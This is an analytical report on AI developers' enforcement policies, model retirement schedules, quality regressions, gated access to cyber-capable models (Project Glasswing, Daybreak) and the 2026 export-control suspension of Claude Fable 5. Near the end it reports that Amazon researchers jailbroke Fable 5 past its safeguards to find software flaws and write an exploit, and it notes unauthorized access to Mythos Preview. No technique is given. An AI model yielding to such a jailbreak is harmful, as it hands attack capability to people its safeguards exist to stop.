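Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of Claude for violations. If it suspects one, Anthropic may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or terminate its access. The usage policy's old wording listed slowing, suspension and termination but no warning, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The new wording allows for a warning but does not promise one. The policy requires only a suspicion, whereas the contract requires a reasonable belief before Anthropic suspends a customer, so a customer challenging a suspension would naturally rely on the contract.

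Until October 2022, developers had to submit their products to OpenAI and wait for approval before launching. In November 2022 OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would look for violations with a mixture of automated and manual methods. This made launching a product much quicker, but a business with a borderline product no longer gets an answer before it invests, and may learn that OpenAI objects only when OpenAI acts against its account.

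Monitoring of this kind can easily mistake legitimate work for misuse. A security company testing a bank's network with the bank's permission sends much the same requests as somebody trying to break in. Anthropic permits this work only with the bank's authorisation, which may not appear anywhere in the requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets such a company explain its work before any ban.

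OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it made a mistake in enforcing its policy, and says "we will work to make things right". The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to a deadline or to keeping the service running during the appeal. After Anthropic cut off Belo, Belo's only recourse was to fill in a form.

To judge whether an appeal is worth much, a business would need to know how many bans of business accounts the developer reverses, and how quickly. Totals for all accounts would be a poor guide because they would include spammers who open accounts in bulk and never appeal. A developer that often banned legitimate businesses by mistake could still report that it reversed very few of its bans.

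### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A developer can replace the model behind a name without the customer changing anything. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes a type of name designed to do this, an "auto-updated alias", which moves to the new stable version as soon as there is one. Customers who want to avoid this can pin a version by setting their software to request one fixed version of the model, often with a date in its name, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101.

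Pinning keeps the customer on the same model until the developer retires it. After that, requests fail. Each developer promises a different minimum notice:

- Besides its 60 days' notice, Anthropic publishes a date, normally a year after release, before which it does not expect to retire the model.
- The six months that OpenAI promises, with an exception for safety and compliance, cover only generally available models. Specialised variants and image models get three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks.
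- Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out. It blocks new access to the old model a month before that date, and names no minimum number of days.
- Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In Microsoft's *Model retirements*, it promises at least 60 days' notice, and at least a year of availability from launch, for generally available models.

The same OpenAI model can therefore come with six months' notice from OpenAI and 60 days' notice from Microsoft.

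The periods that developers have actually given look like this:

| Model | Minimum in current documentation | Notice date | Retirement date | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 60 days | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| GPT-5 | 6 months | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 6 months | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
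| GPT Image 2 | 3 months | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 92 days |
| Google's Imagen 4 | No number of days | 15 June 2026 | 17 August 2026 | 63 days |

Anthropic has kept its promise but gives much less notice than it did in 2025. It gave 181 days for the models it retired that July, and 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced in 2026. The "not sooner than" retirement dates are more useful for planning. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. A business that adopts a Claude model at launch can expect about a year of use, but if it spends nine months testing the model first, it may have only a few months left.

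OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was about half the six-month minimum it promises for generally available models. It cites no safety or compliance reason in its list of retirements. Those versions had already been available for well over a year, and OpenAI sometimes gives more notice than it has to. In September 2025, it gave users of an early voice model six months' notice but kept the model running for nearly eight. Still, a customer that planned its 2027 budget around the six-month promise would have expected too much notice for two of OpenAI's most familiar models.

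OpenAI has also shortened the notice it promises for image models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* did not list them among the exceptions to its six-month minimum. OpenAI later added them to the exceptions that get three months' notice, and then gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT Image 2. It had been recommending that model as the replacement for GPT Image 1, which it shut down on 23 October. A customer that switched to GPT Image 2 on the last day learned 18 days later that it would have to switch again.

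In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew the API version of the GPT-4o model that powered ChatGPT. It recommended that customers switch to a ChatGPT version of GPT-5.1, which it shut down in July. When developers retire replacements this quickly, businesses can tell little from a single model's notice period about how often they will have to repeat their tests.

A company can change its recommended replacement for a model during the notice period. Before GPT-5's shutdown date, OpenAI changed its suggested replacement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6.1 Sol. Both earlier suggestions remain usable, but a customer that tested one of them in July might reasonably wonder whether to start testing again.

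Customers also misunderstand which names a retirement covers. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer using a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether switching to the undated name would avoid that version's retirement. OpenAI's August retirement list showed only the dated version. The current list shows both names with the same shutdown date, so switching would not have helped.

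Google's retirement dates for a model depend on which Google service the customer uses. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed 30 June as the retirement date for Imagen 4. On 15 June, according to a copy of Google's changelog published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google told developers using its separate Gemini API that the model would shut down there on 17 August. On Google's developer forum, a customer that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked how to plan a move when the newer models were still previews. Google Cloud later gave 16 October as the earliest retirement date for the two models, so the customer probably got more time than it had feared.

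Businesses that have fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, such as thousands of past claims letters, face a harder problem. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model together with the model it is based on. It also began closing its self-service fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, when organisations that had never used it lost the option. Those that still use it will be unable to train new versions from 6 January 2027. After that, a customer whose fine-tuned model reaches its shutdown date can't repeat the training on a newer model through this service.

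Sometimes a retired model has no successor. OpenAI gave six months' notice before it shut down its Sora 2 video models and their API in September 2026, and it listed no replacement. Six months is decent notice for switching models, but a business that sold video made with Sora had to find another supplier or discontinue the product.

### Changes that came without notice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. The software developer Simon Willison noted that there was no transition period. People who relied on the old model protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. The API was not affected, so the removal mainly hurt people and firms that used ChatGPT directly.

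OpenAI (2026) announced the final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 29 January 2026, giving most users 15 days' notice before it took effect on 13 February. Business customers could keep using the model until 3 April inside custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that firms build for particular jobs, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's main argument for the removal was low use. It reported that only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, but the removal still affected any firm among them.

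A model can also get worse while its name and version stay the same, as Claude did in August and September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three separate faults. Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, inserted odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses more often than they should have. The first fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company's status report (reproduced in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Pinning a version did not help, because the fault was in how Anthropic ran the model.

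Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud, but reached 16% on Anthropic's own platform in the worst hour. The errors were also unevenly spread across users, because once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too. At a rate of 0.18%, a firm making 10,000 requests a day would expect 18 misrouted requests, but they might all affect the same employee, who would conclude that Claude had stopped working.

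Anthropic could not have warned anyone about these faults, because it didn't know about them. It admitted that it took too long to notice them. It could have told customers sooner that it was investigating, which would have saved some of them from searching their own software for errors.

In spring 2026 the quality of Claude Code declined for about six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three product changes, not to the models or the API. Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April, according to MCP.Directory's *Why Claude felt dumber in early 2026*. Claw Times describes the other two changes. A bug made Claude repeatedly lose track of its earlier reasoning until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to be less wordy. Weeks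 of internal testing had suggested that this was safe, but later tests showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, reset all subscribers' usage limits, and promised tighter control over its instructions to the model, broader testing and more gradual releases. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and security professionals had warned that the tool might be producing dangerously poor code, according to Fortune (2026). LeadDev, a publication for software managers, welcomed the explanation's detail but quoted the view that developers most value a signal during the incident, even before anybody knows the cause.

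Outsiders find it hard to prove a decline like this. Daily users notice a model's failures more as the novelty wears off, and complaints often don't hold up in controlled tests, as MCP.Directory acknowledges. The best public evidence in 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 actions by the model, according to *Mystery solved*. Records on that scale can show that the tool's behaviour changed, but they can't separate the effects of three overlapping changes, and the real work they record may have become harder over the period.

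*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Critics argued that the drop reflected a change in how the model answered and did not show a loss of ability. The distinction may matter little to a business, since its product breaks either way. But the study compared two dated versions of GPT-4, so a customer that had pinned the March version would have avoided the drop.

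The most practical defence is to keep a fixed set of real cases with known good answers and run them every week on the same pinned version. If the results suddenly get worse, the customer has evidence to show the developer. A large bank can do this easily, but the regional insurer would have to rely on its vendor.

### Detailed rules or general principles

Besides its rules for customers, OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values, including honesty and care, and dropped much of its detailed style guidance. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

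Suppose the insurer's vendor uses an OpenAI model and tells it never to mention the insurance ombudsman, an independent body that hears complaints, in letters that refuse a claim. If a specific rule covered this, the vendor could look up whether the model should obey. Under general principles, the model has to weigh the instruction against honesty towards the policyholder and concern for her interests. The vendor can only guess the result until it tests the model, and the next version may weigh these differently.

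Detailed rules leave gaps and sometimes conflict, and models have never followed them perfectly. A principle may also last through several generations of models while specific rules change. Principles are probably harder to plan around for a narrow product that does the same thing thousands of times, such as drafting claims letters. They may be easier for a general office assistant, which is constantly used in situations that no rule covers.

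That same autumn, however, Anthropic's usage policy defined its high-risk areas in much greater detail, and OpenAI's spelled out what counts as a high-stakes action. A company using OpenAI's models now has a more precise description of its own duties but a less detailed one of how the product should behave.

### Why developers change things so quickly

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces users who value a particular model to switch and prevents researchers from repeating their studies. It has promised to preserve the old models' weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. OpenAI gave reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons for retiring models in an email to customers, which one of them posted as *Deprecation notice*.

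Developers change their usage rules mainly in response to misuse. Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It also wanted rules for the longer, more independent work that Claude was doing far more of than a year earlier. A company that waited several years between revisions would leave its customers with rules written for much less capable products.

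These are good reasons for making changes, but they don't explain the length of the notice. Anthropic also needed capacity in 2025, and it gave about six months' notice for several of the models it retired that year. Longer notice would require Anthropic to keep servers running for the customers who move last. At present, those customers have to test and rewrite their products in a hurry instead.

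Developers may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after its shutdown date if they arrange with the sales team to pay for dedicated capacity. OpenAI does not list a price with its retirement schedule, and a small vendor with one product may not be able to afford the capacity.

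## Who gets access when a company decides a model is too dangerous for general release?

A model can put a business at a disadvantage even if the business has never used it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave only approved organisations access to their most capable tools for security work. Some banks and security firms spent months trying to get approval.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

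Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the security flaws the model found in tests. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

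Because attackers could also use its model to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations search their own software first. Its 11 launch partners included three big cloud providers (AWS, Google and Microsoft), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) and one bank, JPMorganChase. The others were Apple, Cisco, Broadcom, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

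Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic separately donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and said more about how it chose partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

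This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible, because a flaw that Microsoft fixes in Windows is fixed for every firm that installs the update. But it favours companies that make widely used software over companies that only use it. A bank with two million customers would fall far short of 100 million people, even if its code were older and more vulnerable than anything on the partners' systems.

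Anthropic did not fully control who used the model, either. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group had unauthorized access from the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A leak to a few people is much less dangerous than a general release, but each additional partner or contractor creates another possible route to unauthorized access.

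### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI had started vetting users for security work two months earlier. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company explained that it would check who was asking because defenders and attackers can send identical requests. Approved users would get fewer refusals, and teams that wanted the most permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

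By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for approved defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A business that OpenAI turned down could therefore still use a similar model, but not for some tasks, whereas a business outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview.

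OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider security programme, in May and added the Blue and Red tiers in August. It checks individuals' government ID and has required them to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably helps a security vendor more than a firm that only wants to protect itself. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

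Anthropic opened a comparable application process on 6 October 2026, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move to its highest tier. The two companies' tiers now look like this:

| Tier | Open to | Main uses | Target reply time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
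| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, testing fixes | None stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research | None stated |

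Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the evidence an applicant needs in enough detail for a firm to prepare. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and supplies a recent piece of client work or a reference.

Other grounds for refusal are harder to plan for. In an earlier October version of the same page, Anthropic said it considers the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days, which helps a firm that sent the wrong certificate but not one whose main customer is a police force. Anthropic's instructions for refused applicants do not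 offer a review by anyone else, and the company reserves "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### What exclusion means for a business

Security companies compete on how many flaws they find and how quickly. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access to Mythos Preview from the first day, while their smaller rivals had no published way to apply for it unless they maintained open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A firm with good contacts at Anthropic presumably had a better chance than an equally qualified firm that was unknown there.

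The regional insurer from the earlier example has no use for Mythos itself, because it writes no software. It benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but the program that sorts its claims letters is no safer unless that program's vendor can search it for flaws too. Since 21 August, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than direct access. Claude Security is also much more useful to the insurer's vendor than a place on a waiting list, provided the vendor pays for an Enterprise plan.

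Approval alone does not let a security firm use the model for its clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a firm sells, and does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and directs firms with outside customers to a partner programme. Access also depends on the cloud provider. Most businesses that buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock cannot yet use Anthropic's verification programme, because Bedrock does not support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic requires.

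An approved customer's tier may also cover less as new models appear. When OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue in August, the tier reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the company's leading models. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue customers get the standard safeguards, and only Red customers get fewer refusals. How much this matters depends on the work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95.0%. In another OpenAI test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting flaws.

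Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted when access would widen. In April Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, and it gave no date for similar models. Two months later it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public, but with safeguards that blocked much security work. Businesses could not apply for the security capabilities until October. A firm deciding in April whether to hire outside testers or wait for Mythos could not have known that applications would open six months later.

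### Banks and their regulators

Banks were especially worried because many run old software they wrote themselves, which no outside supplier will fix. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions.

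Canadian banks and regulators met three days later, on 10 April, according to the Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). The meeting was for senior executives in a group led by the central bank. The group includes the six largest domestic banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and the banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). They met to share information, not in response to an attack. OSFI said it did not plan to change its guidelines in the short term.

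On 29 April, OSFI emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers to warn that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online and based on documents obtained under Canada's access-to-information law. OSFI was asking banks to work faster but could not give them access to Mythos. The Canadian government said it had access to Project Glasswing, but it was unclear whether any Canadian bank was using the model.

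American banks got access first. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were soon testing the model. In late April, people familiar with Anthropic's plans said European and British banks would get access soon, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that these banks were still waiting in mid-May and that Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies. A briefing could alert banks to risks, but without access they could not use the model to search their code.

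By mid-July very few banks in Britain had access to Mythos, and most of those were the British operations of American lenders, according to Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The US government was restricting access by then, so the delay was not only Anthropic's choice. Harriet Rees, a bank executive whom the British finance ministry had appointed to promote AI in the sector, concluded that Britain should build its own models and work with AI companies outside the US, including some in China and France.

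In July, the European Central Bank told banks to fix AI-related gaps in their cybersecurity by 31 October (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). Anthropic opened applications for its Mythos models 25 days before that deadline. Banks could do much of the work with other tools, but a bank that wanted to check its systems with the model that had alarmed its regulators had very little time left.

### Releasing a weaker model to everyone

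Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, instead reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, and made it available to everyone. Removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the weakened version kept about five sixths of the improvement.

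Businesses have reason to prefer this approach because they don't have to apply, prove who they are or wait for a decision, and Moonshot can't take back a copy they have downloaded. But attackers get the same model on the same day, and Moonshot can't see what they do with it. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, perhaps restoring some of the ability that Moonshot removed. Removing that ability also takes it away from defenders who wanted it for legitimate tests, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can allow it for some customers and block it for others.

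### Should the company choose?

Anthropic's main argument for selective access was that defenders had limited time to prepare. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. Until then, Anthropic's partners could look for flaws with a tool that most attackers did not have, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for flaws at the same time as the partners.

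The number of flaws found overstates the benefit, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the slowest part of the work. Businesses also fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks without Mythos, using Claude Security when it still ran on a publicly available model, according to CyberScoop. Even so, Anthropic was probably right to hold Mythos Preview back, because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse and knew of no other developer that had them.

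The case against private selection can be made even if Anthropic chose well. Just Security argues that the public should feel relieved by the decision but not protected, because it depended on one company's goodwill. It wants regulators to have the power to hold back a release. That power would determine whether a model goes on general sale, but somebody would still have to decide whether a bank in New York gets to use the model before one in Toronto during the pause.

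Anthropic has commercial interests in that decision. AWS, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to Claude, and every partner is a potential paying customer once its credits run out. Almost anyone would include all three among the companies whose software needs protecting, and there is no evidence that Anthropic chose them for the wrong reasons. But a rival cloud provider that was left out could not check this, because Anthropic did not publish how it had ranked the candidates. Secrecy was easier to defend in the first few weeks, when Anthropic had to act quickly, than in July. The criteria it published in October show that it can explain much of its selection without helping attackers.

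In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could rank applicants by need and hear complaints from those it refused. In October Anthropic was still running the application process itself and reviewing applications for the highest tier with the US government.

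## What did customers experience when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn for 19 days?

Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, three days after it went on sale, and began to get it back on 1 July. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Customers could go back to an older Claude model, but they had at most a few hours' warning, and few could claim any money back.

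### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to only a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

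Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

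Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

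At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

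### The cut-off

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) reports that he could still use Fable 5 at 9:01pm, after Anthropic had announced the withdrawal, so he wrote a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57pm, but at 9:59pm the script got an error: "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8."

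Anthropic kept the model running for four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, but few customers can have made much use of that time. The letter arrived at 10:21pm London time on a Friday, and Anthropic cut off access at 2:59 the next morning. A British firm with a product built on Fable 5 would probably have learned of the withdrawal when its requests failed. A developer in Bengaluru who runs a community of more than 17,000 engineers wrote on Collabnix that he and most of its members had lost access overnight.

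Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working. A firm that had used Fable 5 for three days may have needed to do little more than restore the previous week's settings to return to Opus 4.8. Switching back was harder for firms that didn't know where they were using Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told customers to search their internal tools, sales platforms and software agents for anything that could call either model, including systems that adopt the newest model automatically.

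Greenberg Traurig also warned that a firm might need to check its promises to clients, its data rules and its regulatory duties before sending the same work to another model. The regional insurer's vendor could have switched the claims program to Opus 4.8 in minutes, but if the insurer had approved only Fable 5 for letters to policyholders, it would still have needed to test the older model first.

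### Losses and refunds

Only one business appears to have described serious harm publicly and in detail. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The reported parts of its complaint include no figure for the loss.

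Legion argued that a company can't regain competitive ground it loses during a suspension. That is plausible in a fast-moving market, but every rival that used Fable 5 lost access on the same evening, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. The suspension weakened Legion's position only against rivals that relied on other developers' models.

Legion LegalTech claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 but sued the US rather than Anthropic, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Its complaint accepts that Anthropic "took no independent action", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. A claim against Anthropic would have been difficult anyway, because Anthropic's contract allows suspension when the law prohibits it from serving a customer.

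No documented figure exists for any customer's loss or for the total. The losses were probably small for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because few firms could have rebuilt a product around it in three days. They would be a poor guide to the losses from a similar order after a year of use.

Anthropic does not normally refund payments, but it offered partial refunds to customers who had upgraded to a Pro, Max or Team plan between 9 and 14 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026). To get the refund, they had to cancel by 20 June, when nobody knew how soon Fable 5 would return. A small firm that took the refund therefore also gave up its plan's access to the Claude models that still worked. A customer that had bought its plan in May, before Fable 5 existed, apparently got no refund.

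Customers who paid per API request didn't pay for requests they couldn't make, but the reported offer did not cover their engineers' time or the cost of a substitute.

### What firms outside the United States could do

A foreign firm could not solve the problem by applying for a licence itself. Anthropic had to apply through the Commerce Department's online system, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Steptoe pointed out that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all its foreign users to restore the service this way.

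Foreign firms could switch models, wait or ask their own governments to complain. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), advised clients to find out what remedies their contracts gave them and which of their processes would stop if a model disappeared. It also noted that no British model could compete with Fable 5. So a British firm that wanted a similarly strong model would probably have had to buy from another American company, which the US government could restrict in the same way.

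### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, without consulting the public. It has often sent them to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

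Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds the letter cites. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China.

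The ban applied to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". If a French developer on a work visa in Chicago used Fable 5, the government would count that as an export to France. Her French colleague with permanent residence could use the model, because the rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign.

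It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives a copy. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS control remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS clearly had that power already. The military-intelligence rule is also an odd basis for a ban that covered civilians, such as a dentist in Toronto.

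Writing before the letter was public, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority at least plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology broadly, so a model's answer might count as technology if somebody needed it to build tools for a cyberattack. BIS could also argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which would make giving them access similar to handing over the technology.

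*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), gives the practical case for the order. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and examine the evidence afterwards. This justifies acting quickly but not using nationality as the test for access, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

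The Commerce Department asserted that the deemed-export rule extends to models sold over the internet, but it lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court is known to have upheld its claim. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing the episode as formal confirmation that the rule covers such models.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

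Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

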